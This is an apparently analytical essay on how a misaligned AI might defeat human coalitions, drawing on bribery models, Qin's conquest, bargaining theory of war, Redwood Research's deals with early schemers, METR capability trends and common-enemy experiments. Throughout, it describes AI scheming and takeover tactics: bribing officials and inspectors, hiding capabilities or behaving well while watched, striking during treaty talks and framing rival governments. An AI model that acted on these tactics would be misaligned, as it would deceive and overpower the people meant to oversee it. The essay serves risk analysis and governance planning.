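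Rasmusen and Ramseyer also list other explanations for small bribes. Bribery is risky for the person paying, corrupt legislators may undercut each other, and a lobbyist may pay less for a law that the next legislature could repeal. Their examples don't show how much each cause lowers the bribes. These explanations mostly concern why the buyer pays little, and the model adds a reason why legislators might accept a bribe smaller than their loss from the deal.

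In the same model, legislators ban bribery and fund the ban's enforcement because they expect to sell their votes for almost nothing. They therefore have little to lose by making sales illegal, and the ban protects them from each other. In larger legislatures, bribes are smaller and a ban is more likely.

Expectations matter less in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, where the members of a committee all dislike a proposal but none knows how much the others dislike it. Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that members settle on the voting pattern that gives the proposal the lowest chance of passing. This rules out a panic like the one among Rasmusen and Ramseyer's legislators, but bribery is still cheap.

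For example, suppose a proposal passes if two of three members vote yes. Each member would suffer a loss between 0 and 1 if it passed, with every value equally likely, and only that member knows the figure. If the buyer bribes just two members, both votes are essential, so each bribe has to cover the largest possible loss, for a total cost of 2.

If the buyer bribes all three, each member's vote matters only when exactly one of the others votes yes. Suppose everyone votes yes when their own loss is below some level *v*. The chance of being decisive is then 2*v*(1 − *v*), and a member whose loss is exactly *v* expects a yes vote to cost

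*v* × 2*v*(1 − *v*) = 2*v*²(1 − *v*).

This is highest when *v* is two-thirds, where it equals 8/27. Any bribe above 8/27 therefore gets all three votes, at a total cost of about 0.89. Buying one more vote than needed cuts the total cost by more than half. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that, in committees that do not require unanimity, the cheapest plan is to offer bribes to at least about 50 percent more members than the buyer needs, or to everyone if the committee is smaller than that. The more the members' possible losses vary, the more members the cheapest plan includes, up to the whole committee.

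The same formula applies to the agreement among ten states with a threshold of seven, if each state's stake is a private figure between 0 and 100. Bribing only the four states needed to break the agreement costs up to 400. Offering all ten a little over 10 each costs about 100, although together the states would lose 500 on average. An adversary with a modest budget may therefore do better by approaching every member than by concentrating on a few weak ones.

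### Qin and the six states

Between 230 and 221 BC the state of Qin, in what is now northwestern China, conquered its six remaining rivals: Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi. The rivals had formed alliances against it on and off for about a century. The main account of how Qin broke these alliances is the *Records of the Grand Historian*, which Sima Qian completed in the early first century BC.

According to Sima Qian, in 313 BC the Qin minister Zhang Yi promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was about 400 meters) if Chu would break with its ally Qi. The king did so, against the advice of one of his ministers, and sent an envoy to collect the land. Zhang Yi told the envoy that he had promised six *li*. In anger, Chu went to war with Qin without its ally, and lost the battle and more land.

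Later bribes went to individuals. In 247 BC a prince of Wei led the armies of five states to a victory over Qin. Qin then spent 10,000 measures of gold in Wei, paying people with a grudge against the prince to spread a rumor that he wanted the throne. The king of Wei took away his command. Ten years later the strategist Wei Liao advised the king of Qin to bribe the powerful ministers of all six rival states, and estimated that defeating them would cost no more than 300,000 pieces of gold. The king's envoys carried gold and jade for ministers who would take gifts, and Qin sent assassins after some who would not.

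In 229 BC Qin faced Li Mu, a Zhao general who had already beaten its armies. Qin paid a favorite of the king of Zhao to accuse Li Mu of planning a revolt. The king had him killed, and about three months later Qin captured the king. In Qi, the chief minister and many of his followers took Qin's gold and advised their king neither to prepare for war nor to help the other five states. Qin conquered those five, and in 221 BC Qi surrendered with hardly a fight.

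Qin could keep these payments small because it was bribing ministers, not whole states. A minister who sells bad advice keeps all of the gold and bears only a small part of the harm to his country. In the ten-state example, an adversary that finds the right official may need to pay far less than 100, even if the government as a whole would never accept that price.

Sima Qian wrote more than a century after these events, under the Han dynasty, which took power after Qin collapsed and had little reason to praise Qin's methods. Much of his material on diplomacy came from collections of stories about clever advisers, which included speeches that nobody could have recorded. He himself warned that people had credited Su Qin, the supposed founder of the great alliance against Qin, with the deeds of others. Texts excavated at Mawangdui in 1973 suggest that Su Qin lived decades later than Sima Qian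 thought. A historian who wanted to blame defeat on bad character would also have had reason to favor stories about corrupt ministers.

Even if Qin paid every reported bribe, it might not have needed to. Wei Liao himself compared the rival rulers to the heads of Qin's districts, and Sima Qian reports that Qin sent 600,000 men against Chu. The gold probably made the conquest quicker and cheaper, but the sources can't show whether the alliances would have held without it.

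### What an AI could offer

A misaligned AI could offer money, but it would have to earn or steal it first. It might do better to offer technology, because a design for a drug or a chip costs almost nothing to copy. Selling the same design to all ten members of a coalition would cost the AI little more than selling it to one, and offering bribes to everyone is often the cheapest plan.

Military technology also harms those who do not have it. Suppose two rival states each gain 100 if they both refuse an AI's offer of a new weapon. A state that accepts alone gains 50 and its rival loses 80, and if both accept, the weapons cancel out and neither gains anything. Each state prefers to refuse if the other does. But a state that refuses while its rival accepts loses 80, so refusing has the higher expected payoff only if the rival is at least 62 percent likely to refuse too. The AI could therefore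 get both states to accept, even though both would be better off refusing.

The AI's offer also has to be credible. Members need little trust if the AI delivers in advance, and they can test a drug or a weapon before they leave the coalition, although they might miss a hidden flaw. A promise of a future share is much harder to believe, because nobody may be able to enforce it once the coalition has collapsed. The king of Chu broke his alliance with Qi in return for land that Qin then refused to hand over. The AI's copies and successors might not honor its promise either.

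No later payment could compensate a government that expected the AI to kill everyone. An official who takes cash from what looks like an ordinary company doesn't have to consider that risk. An AI that copied Qin would therefore approach inspectors and advisers before it approached their governments.

### Raising the price

A coalition can make itself more expensive to buy off by lowering the number of members its agreement needs. If the agreement among ten equal states needs only five members instead of seven, the adversary has to buy six states instead of four, for just over 600 instead of 400. Landeo describes an experiment by Angela Smith in which sellers kept a rival out less often when they needed a larger fraction of the buyers to sign. The number of buyers made no significant difference. Lowering the threshold helps less against an adversary that can bribe everyone at once. Under Louis-Sidois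 and Musolff's assumptions, moving it from seven to five raises the total bribe only from about 100 to about 150.

Negotiators can't always choose the threshold, either. If any one state could build a dangerous AI, a treaty that required only seven of ten states would leave three that could still build one.

Members can also pay each other to stay. If an adversary offers one state just over 100 to break an agreement that needs everyone, the other nine stand to lose 900 in total, so together they could easily outbid it. The ozone fund for developing countries worked on a similar principle. But the nine have to learn about the offer in time, and if members are paid to stay, each has a reason to claim an offer it never received. Spier and Che suggest that plaintiffs facing a divisive defendant use such payments, along with voting rules and promises not to accept discriminatory offers. Landeo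 and Spier found that buyers resisted best when the seller had to treat them alike and they could communicate, which suggests that such promises could help a coalition whose members can talk.

Punishing states that sell raises the price of bribing them. If a state that sells will suffer a penalty of 50, the single bribe that breaks a unanimous agreement rises from just over 100 to just over 150. The penalty matters even more for cheap bribes. The conditional offer to five states rises from 5 to 255, because each state now needs 51 even when its departure makes no difference. However, an agreement that collapses at the first departure may leave nobody willing to impose the penalty, which is another reason to avoid needing every member. Punishing on weak evidence would also give the adversary a reason to frame loyal members.

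Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes an unusual enforcer for agreements on AI, a future superintelligence. He wants a widely endorsed public statement that anyone who gains by breaking such an agreement should lose more than they gained. A friendly and cooperative superintelligence would know about the statement, perhaps from its training data, and could punish the people who had broken a treaty to build it, or refuse to reward them. A government tempted to race in secret would have to worry that the AI it built might turn against it.

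The proposal is cheap and needs no inspectors, but it addresses the temptation to gain from an AI that shares human values, which is different from bribery. A misaligned AI would have no reason to punish people it had bribed. Manheim accepts that an AI might not care about the agreement, and replies that building such a system would be even more foolish. That is true, but a government can be foolish, or mistaken about what it has built. He claims only that the statement would shift incentives "at least marginally".

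### Making the AI an offer

Humans could also try to buy off members of the other side. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the control of untrusted AI, considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to take over. People would offer to pay such an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and report security holes. Redwood Research suggests donating the money to a foundation whose trustees would spend it on the AI's behalf for any purpose that was not harmful. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its word.

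An early AI might accept an offer from humans because its other options are poor. Redwood Research defines an early AI as one with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI would expect a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model might well have different goals. It could negotiate with humans now, but it could only gamble that a later AI, which does not exist yet, would reward its help.

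Humans who offer an AI a deal have to make their promises credible. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sue for breach of contract, which is one reason for the foundation. Developers sometimes train models on invented facts, so an AI has reason to suspect that an offer is a trick. It would also normally forget the negotiation, while the humans would remember anything it had given away. Redwood Research recommends starting with small deals that pay out immediately, so that people build a record of keeping promises, and compensating a model for the risk of admitting to misalignment. A harmless model might read about the payments and falsely claim to be a schemer, so payment would depend on evidence that the AI really had been scheming and had something to offer.

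Such deals are much less likely to work with an AI that already has a good chance of winning, especially if it values every additional share of the future as much as the last. It might ignore the offer or demand an enormous amount in return. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's chances improve drastically once it can do all AI research itself, so people would have to set up the foundation and establish a reputation for paying before then.

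## How an adversary hides and strikes first

Governments need time to make a treaty against a dangerous AI or a deal with one. An adversary can shorten that time by hiding warning signs, or by acting before governments are ready if it learns of their plans. A volcano, by contrast, produces the same tremors whether or not a geologist is recording them, and it will not erupt early because the villages below have started to plan an evacuation.

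### Warning, recognition, negotiation, enforcement

Governments respond to a shared danger in roughly four steps. Someone notices a warning, enough governments recognize that the danger is real, they negotiate an agreement, and they enforce it. An adversary can interfere with each step.

| Step | Passive hazard | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Signs appear whoever is watching | Can hide the signs, or behave well while people watch |
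| Recognition | Evidence builds up as the hazard grows | Can supply innocent explanations or make a rival look guilty |
| Negotiation | The talks do not change the date of the harm | Can prolong the talks, or strike before they end |
| Enforcement | Each member that complies reduces the harm | Can look for gaps, or strike before inspections begin |

Suppose that a catastrophe is due in 60 months and that recognition takes 12 months, negotiation 18 and enforcement 18. If the first warning comes today, the coalition finishes after 48 months, with a year to spare. If an adversary hides the signs for 18 months, the coalition finishes after 66 months, six months too late.

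The adversary doesn't have to keep to the 60-month date either. When talks open in month 30, it learns that a coalition is forming and that full protection is still 36 months away. The best time to strike is probably during negotiations, when the coalition has shown that it is hostile but can't yet do much to stop an attack.

However, hiding limits what an adversary can do. An AI that behaves well whenever people might be watching has to do useful work for them in the meantime, and it can gain power only in ways nobody will notice.

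### Why both sides may fight when a deal would be better

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a deal both would prefer to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out the bargaining theory of war to explain why the two sides sometimes fail to reach such a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory to people and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly equal power.

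Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and give the winner the remaining 80. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war.

Hidden information can remove that option. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 from fighting, and no split of 100 gives both 56. With these costs, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent.

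Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about their chances of winning a war more than human enemies usually do. An AI's test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and there is no past war of this kind to learn from. Many people may also assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent, and so see no need to bargain with it. An AI that hides its strength to avoid alarming people makes this worse, because people who underestimate it will offer it too little.

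Shifting power can lead to war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose people and an AI have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war destroys a fifth of whatever is left to divide, and the winner takes the rest. Because the AI is improving, people would have a 90 percent chance of winning this year but only 10 percent next year.

If people fight now, they expect 144 (0.9 × 160). If they wait, they can get at most the whole 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 72 from fighting (0.9 × 80), so it would not accept less, leaving people at most 28. Waiting therefore gets them at most 128, so they do better by attacking.

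The AI expects only 16 from that war. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 150 and the AI 50 over the two years. But the AI can't credibly promise to settle for 50 next year, when it could demand 72. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and a war that a declining side starts for this reason is a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

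Small changes in power are less dangerous. If people's chance of winning fell only from 90 to 70 percent, waiting would be worth up to 176, and they would have no reason to attack. Goldstein worries that AI could improve in sudden jumps, especially once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

Some bargains are hard to strike because they would shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. An AI that agrees to have one is weaker from then on, and so less able to make people keep their side of the deal.

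### Why a growing AI might wait

The improving AI in the example may also decide to attack first. If surprise would raise its chance of winning this year from 10 to 25 percent, attacking first is worth 40 (0.25 × 160), compared with 16 if people attack first. Goldstein points out that a rising power may strike first because it foresees a preventive war.

But if people leave the AI alone this year, it can expect at least 72 next year, compared with 40. With these numbers, the AI should wait unless it thinks people are more than 57 percent likely to attack this year. Public progress toward a treaty to shut it down would raise the AI's estimate of that risk, so a coalition that forms slowly and in the open may provoke the attack it is trying to prevent.

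Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities. A cap would reduce people's fear of a stronger AI next year, but it would also remove the AI's reason to wait. If the odds stayed at 90 to 10, the AI would still expect 40 from a surprise attack, and people would expect 144 from attacking. A deal that gave the AI between 40 and 56 over the two years would be better for both sides than attacking, so a cap makes peace possible if people will concede something. People who expected the AI to break its word, or who thought its share would be dangerous in itself, would probably refuse.

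An AI that expects to grow stronger would leave people more time before it acts than one that expects to grow weaker. An early system that expects a newer model to replace it, like the ones Redwood Research hopes to make deals with, has to act soon or lose its chance, but it would be a weaker opponent. The extra time that a growing AI leaves is valuable only if people use it to discover what the AI is planning or to improve their defenses faster than the AI improves.

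Goldstein models humanity as a single side that can decide to attack or make an offer. In reality, governments would first have to agree with each other, which gives an AI even more reason to expect it can safely wait. He also limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. A far stronger system might not bargain with people, just as people don't bargain with ants.

### How fast governments have reached agreements

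The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted both Chernobyl conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the reactor exploded. One obliges states to warn others about a nuclear accident whose effects could cross a border, and the other sets out how states can request and provide help.

Other factors besides cross-border fallout and an existing agency contributed to this speed. The IAEA had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and it had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The Soviet Union was a member, so there was no dispute over where to meet. In August, Soviet officials gave the IAEA a detailed account of the accident.

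The conventions also didn't require any country to close a reactor or give up an advantage over a rival. A ban on training advanced AI would require its members to give up far more, so it would probably take longer to negotiate, even if the negotiators were equally well prepared.

Most agreements take longer than five months. Negotiators took 14 months to write the treaty banning land mines, even with a procedure designed to be quick. In December 2021, during COVID-19, governments agreed to write a pandemic treaty, and they adopted it in 2025 without the United States. The ozone treaty came 13 years after scientists first described the danger. Even a severe accident may not produce a treaty. The 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a nonbinding plan.

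None of these hazards could influence the talks. The reactor could not wait to explode until the IAEA was busy with something else.

### Whether a crisis would bring governments together

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, who work with the London policy institute Chatham House, argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that governments may cooperate on AI only after a crisis. They write that the United States and China both put national advantage first and that neither better summits nor clearer principles will change that. A crisis could, because it makes inaction damaging and lets leaders act without the usual vetoes. Their list of possible crises includes losing control of an AI system.

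They do not think a crisis is enough by itself. Leaders have to present it as a shared emergency, and someone needs accepted authority to act. Existing institutions and shared interests, which helped after Chernobyl, matter too. The opportunity closes when attention moves on. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the financial crisis of 2007–08 that prospects are best when a crisis hurts all the major powers alike. In that crisis, every large economy had failing banks at the same time, and regulators understood how the trouble spread.

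An adversary that understood these conditions would avoid creating them. It could harm one country at a time, leave evidence pointing to a rival government, and keep each incident too small to justify an emergency. Confusion about causes is often enough to slow cooperation. Governments still argue about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and the dispute made the United States and China less willing to work together.

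The cases Wilkinson and colleagues study include one with a human attacker, the WannaCry attack of May 2017. The program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. That evening an independent researcher stopped it from spreading by buying an internet domain name. Governments later blamed a group linked to North Korea. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with strengthening national cybersecurity agencies and helping to clarify what states should not do to each other online. The attackers did little to avoid such a response, and a more careful adversary would have stolen from fewer victims for longer.

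Most of the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues imagine are accidents or human misuse, and their argument is much stronger for those. A trading system that fails and freezes the world's markets isn't trying to stop governments from cooperating. The objection applies to a misaligned AI that is capable enough to plan around a political response. Even that AI would be restrained, because to avoid prompting governments to cooperate it would have to give up any attack large enough to alarm everyone but too small to win.

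Preparation helps in both cases. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties before they need them, give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and set up private channels between rivals. In the example that began with a 60-month deadline, suppose a ready-made treaty cut negotiation from 18 months to 3. Even with an 18-month delay in the warning, the coalition would finish in month 51 instead of month 66. The period in which the adversary knew about the coalition and could act before it was ready would shrink from 36 months to 21.

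### Germany, 1938–1941

In November 1937, according to an officer's notes, Hitler told his military commanders that Germany had to expand by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead in weapons would not last. In terms of the bargaining theory, he expected Germany's relative power to peak and then decline, which gave him a reason to fight early. He also had some control over whom to fight and when.

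Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and then demanded the border regions of Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak army mobilized more than a million men that September, and the country had alliances with France and the Soviet Union. But the Soviet promise applied only if France fought first, and France did not want to fight without Britain. At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the border regions, including most of the Czechoslovak fortifications. Poland and Hungary also took territory. In March 1939 Germany occupied the Czech lands without a battle and captured tanks that it used against France the following year.

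Germany's occupation of the Czech lands prompted Britain to promise, sixteen days later, to defend Poland. Britain and France needed Soviet help to make that promise effective, and they spent the summer negotiating for it. Their military delegation traveled by slow ship and reached Moscow on 11 August. The talks stalled because Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory. The German foreign minister flew to Moscow on 23 August and that night signed the pact that Crawford uses as an example of dividing enemies with concessions. Hitler had ordered the attack on Poland for 26 August. When Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland on the 25th, he postponed the attack to 1 September.

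Britain and France declared war but did little fighting in the west while Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland. Other countries hoped that neutrality would protect them. In January 1940 a plane carrying parts of the German invasion plan came down in Belgium, but the Belgian government still would not let French and British armies in before an attack. The leak was one reason Germany changed the plan. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April, and Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and France in May. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

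On 22 June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union, which had been sending it oil and grain under the pact. Stalin had received many warnings, including one from Churchill, but he suspected that Britain was trying to drag him into the war. German officials had said the troops near his border were preparing to invade Britain. Stalin's distrust of Britain, a possible ally, helped the deception work.

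A full coalition formed only after Japan attacked the United States on 7 December 1941 and Germany declared war on it four days later. In early January 1942, almost four years after Germany annexed Austria, 26 governments promised to fight together and not to make a separate peace. Eight of them were in exile because Germany and its allies had already occupied their countries.

The final agreement came less than a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which could support the crisis view. But Britain and the United States had been preparing for much of 1941, and the Soviet Union joined only because Germany had attacked it. A more careful adversary might also avoid Germany's mistakes of attacking the Soviet Union before defeating Britain and unnecessarily declaring war on the United States.

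The case is more useful for understanding negotiation than for understanding warnings. By 1939 most European governments knew that Germany was dangerous. They disagreed about what to do and who should take the risk, and Germany struck while they were disagreeing. Germany also expected to decline, so the case is a poor guide to an AI that expects to keep improving and can wait.

### How fast AI is improving

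METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

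If that pace continued, the time horizon would grow about 2.6 times during a negotiation as short as the one after Chernobyl, and about 15 times during one as long as the land mine talks. A treaty whose limits were based on the models available when talks began could be out of date by the time anyone signed it.

The trend seems more reliable than the exact time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's harder tasks had stronger human testers, that bias could still change the doubling time.

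Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test results exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, people have more time than the trend suggests. His comparison is relevant here because a conflict with an AI would be more like messy real work than like a test with checkable answers.

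Other evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite this estimate as a reason for shortening their forecasts. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, sometime in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers working without AI. That would make Goldstein's sudden power shift more likely, and the shift could come before governments had finished negotiating.

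Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A company's ordinary secrecy can therefore delay recognition even if no AI is hiding anything.

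Concealment by AI systems themselves is a growing concern. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Whether clumsy early systems would give a warning

The first misaligned AI systems to act against people may do it badly. An AI that expects to be replaced soon might act despite poor odds, and another might overestimate its chances. If ten early systems each had an independent 20 percent chance of trying something alarming and failing, the chance of at least one such warning would be about 89 percent. The real chance could be lower, because systems with similar training would tend to behave alike. There have already been some milder warnings. In 2026, several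 companies' models broke into outside systems during security tests.

A failed attempt helps more when there is more time between the first AI that can cause a serious scare and the first that can win. In three years, governments could negotiate something like the land mine treaty and start to enforce it, but if they had only three months, even the Chernobyl timetable would be too slow.

Developers' response to a warning might also hide the problem. Suppose 10 of 100 AI systems are misaligned, and 8 of those 10 are clumsy enough for people to catch. Withdrawing the 8 leaves the 2 that hide best, much as spraying DDT left the mosquitoes that resisted it. The incidents would then stop, and people might reasonably but wrongly conclude the problem was solved.

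People may also disagree about what an incident means. A developer could call it a software fault, and a government could blame a foreign intelligence service, as Stalin blamed the British. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance which AI risks are unacceptable and which events would trigger emergency powers. This agreement would leave less to argue about after a failed attempt, when a more capable system might be only months away.

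## Whether a common enemy makes cooperation easier

An attack by an AI, even a failed one, would give governments a common enemy, which they never had with ozone loss or smallpox. If people unite more readily against an enemy than against a hazard, humanity may be able to cooperate better against a hostile AI than those successes suggest. This is the strongest reply to the critics, and the idea has wide appeal. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, recounts that Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev at the 1985 Geneva summit whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked. Gorbachev said it would, but the story does not cover whether the Soviet Union would still have helped if the aliens had offered it a separate peace.

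### Why an enemy might help

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert thinks people react more strongly to harm that someone intends. In *If only gay sex caused global warming*, Gilbert (2006) complained that the American government was spending billions on terrorism while hardly anyone worried about melting ice that could flood the World Trade Center site. In the KSJD radio transcript *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains* (2019), he says the brain is "especially attuned to threats from agents". According to Zuckerman's notes on one of his talks, Gilbert also said that people worry about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, and ignore influenza, which kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year.

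But Gilbert's argument is about attention, and a frightened country does not necessarily cooperate with others. In Sandler's two-country game, both countries take terrorism seriously, but each responds by pushing the danger onto the other.

The common-enemy effect is the rise in cooperation within a group when it faces an outside opponent. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, reviews the research and uses a broader definition, in which the enemy can also be nature. One explanation he describes is that a threat makes each person's effort more critical. Suppose two farmers will each lose 5 if raiders get into the village, and guard duty costs each guard 2. If one guard is enough, each farmer hopes the other will do it. If the raiders are strong enough that it takes two, neither can leave the job to the other, and guarding is worth it for both if each trusts the other to turn up.

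This explanation works just as well for wolves or a flood. But the need for everyone's effort, which motivates the farmers, becomes a weakness when the enemy can bargain. A farmer ends up at −2 if he guards and −5 if the village falls, so the raiders can buy him off with anything over 3. Because the village needs every farmer, the raiders only have to bribe one.

De Jaegher's other explanations depend more on having an opponent. Some researchers attribute the effect to the psychology of belonging to a group that competes with another. Others treat it as a contest with several players allied against one, or build on the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The research on prejudice may be the most encouraging for a coalition of rival states. According to the University of Mainz's *Unite Against*, experiments since the 1950s have found that a shared threat reduces prejudice between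 groups.

Even an enemy that plans its attacks can make cooperation more stable. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) models people who use resources to build links with each other, knowing that an enemy will cut links or remove members to do the most damage. When links take a lot of resources to build, this threat can sustain efficient networks that would not last without it. However, the enemy in the model cannot pay members to cut their own links.

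### Groups against a hazard

Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a game called the collective-risk social dilemma to measure cooperation against a passive threat. Six students each got €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a fund to prevent simulated climate change. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost it with a probability that the experimenters announced in advance.

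When that probability was 90 percent, 5 of 10 groups reached the target, compared with 1 of 10 at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. The failures at 10 percent made sense, because a student who paid nothing kept €36 on average, while one who paid a fair share kept €20. At 90 percent, half the groups still failed, even though a student who paid nothing then kept only €4 on average if the group failed.

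Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether it matters how precisely people know the danger point. They put 400 students in groups of ten, and each student could buy 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. The group had only 100 cheap chips available, so to avoid the loss it also had to buy 50 expensive ones, or five per person. The students announced nonbinding targets and pledges before buying.

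With a known threshold, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, a single student broke a pledge. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all 10 groups succeeded. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain, with any number from 100 to 200 equally likely, all 20 groups suffered the loss. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, although they had proposed targets of about 166.

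The incentives explain the collapse. If a group needs 150 chips and has bought exactly 150, a student who had skipped one expensive chip would have saved €1 and lost €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so each student wants the others to buy it.

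*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, found that groups cooperate when uncertainty about the tipping point is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp change in between.

The smallpox campaign had an exact target of zero cases. By contrast, nobody knows how capable an AI must be to defeat a coalition, and an AI that hid its abilities would widen the range of guesses. An adversary could thus make cooperation harder without approaching any of the coalition's members. Better tests of AI systems might help just by narrowing the range of guesses.

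### Groups against an opponent

*Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) describes a 1994 experiment by Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef that isolates the effect of an opponent. In one version, three people each chose whether to keep some money or contribute it to benefit their group. In the other, two groups of three played the same game, but each contribution also reduced the other group's earnings. The incentives within each group were the same in both versions. People contributed 27.2 percent of the time without an opposing group and 54.7 percent with one.

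In that experiment both groups could hurt each other, whereas a coalition against a hostile AI would mostly be defending itself. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016) separated attack from defense in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*. They divided 276 people into groups of three attackers and three defenders. Everyone started each round with 20 units of experimental money and decided how much to spend on the fight. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, all six kept what they had not spent.

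Defenders contributed more than attackers, and their contributions varied less. Attackers won only 22.5 percent of the ordinary rounds. De Dreu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping the groups organize. When members could pay to punish each other, the share of attackers who spent nothing fell from 23 to 13 percent, but attackers won no more often. When members decided one after another and could see earlier choices, the attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 35 percent, so their main weakness was coordination.

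The result supports the idea that people defend together well, but the defenders' success was partly due to the rules. Defenders had more to lose and won every tie. If all six players had been purely self-interested and calculated perfectly, attackers would have won about 32 percent of the time. Human defenders reduced that by about 10 percentage points.

The attackers' weakness might not carry over to an AI, since copies of one program may have little trouble acting together. De Dreu and colleagues also calculated that attackers would win 37.5 percent of the time if each side acted as a single player. So a perfectly united attacker would still usually lose, provided it had no more resources than the defenders.

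They point to a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In international disputes since 1816, states that wanted to change the status quo got at least a compromise about 28 percent of the time. Most of the failures were stalemates, and many defenders were single states, so the figure is weak evidence about coalitions.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing these results directly would be misleading because the experiments differ in several ways. The last row of the table comes from the exclusive-contract experiment by Boone and colleagues, in which a seller paid buyers not to cooperate.

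| Experiment | Group size | What a member could lose | Offers to single members | How often the group succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 90 percent risk | 6 | Up to €40 | No | 5 of 10 groups |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, known threshold | 10 | €10 to €20 | No | 18 of 20 groups |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertain threshold | 10 | €10 to €20 | No | 0 of 20 groups |
| De Dreu and colleagues, defenders | 3 | All unspent money | No | 77.5 percent of rounds |
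| Boone and colleagues, buyers | 2 | A gain of 335 points | Yes | 19 to 47 percent of rounds |

Groups facing a known hazard did better than the defenders despite being larger, but they could also make pledges before they decided. The defenders' position was closer to facing an uncertain threshold, because they had to guess how much the attackers would spend. The defenders did far better than the groups of ten that faced an uncertain threshold. Having an enemy could explain this, but so could their smaller groups or the chance to learn over several rounds. The stakes also differed, as De Dreu and colleagues' participants earned €3.62 on average from their decisions, much less than one of Barrett and Dannenberg's students could lose.

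A fairer test keeps the game the same and changes only the source of the threat. Weisel and Zultan cite an experiment in which groups of three tried to keep a company from failing. Players contributed about 7 percentage points more of their money when told that the threat came from rival firms than when told it came from a lack of funds. The difference seemed to shrink as failure became more likely, perhaps because people facing near-certain failure don't need an enemy to motivate them. Players also tended to exaggerate the danger when they could pay to do so, which gives members of a real coalition a reason to discount each other's warnings.

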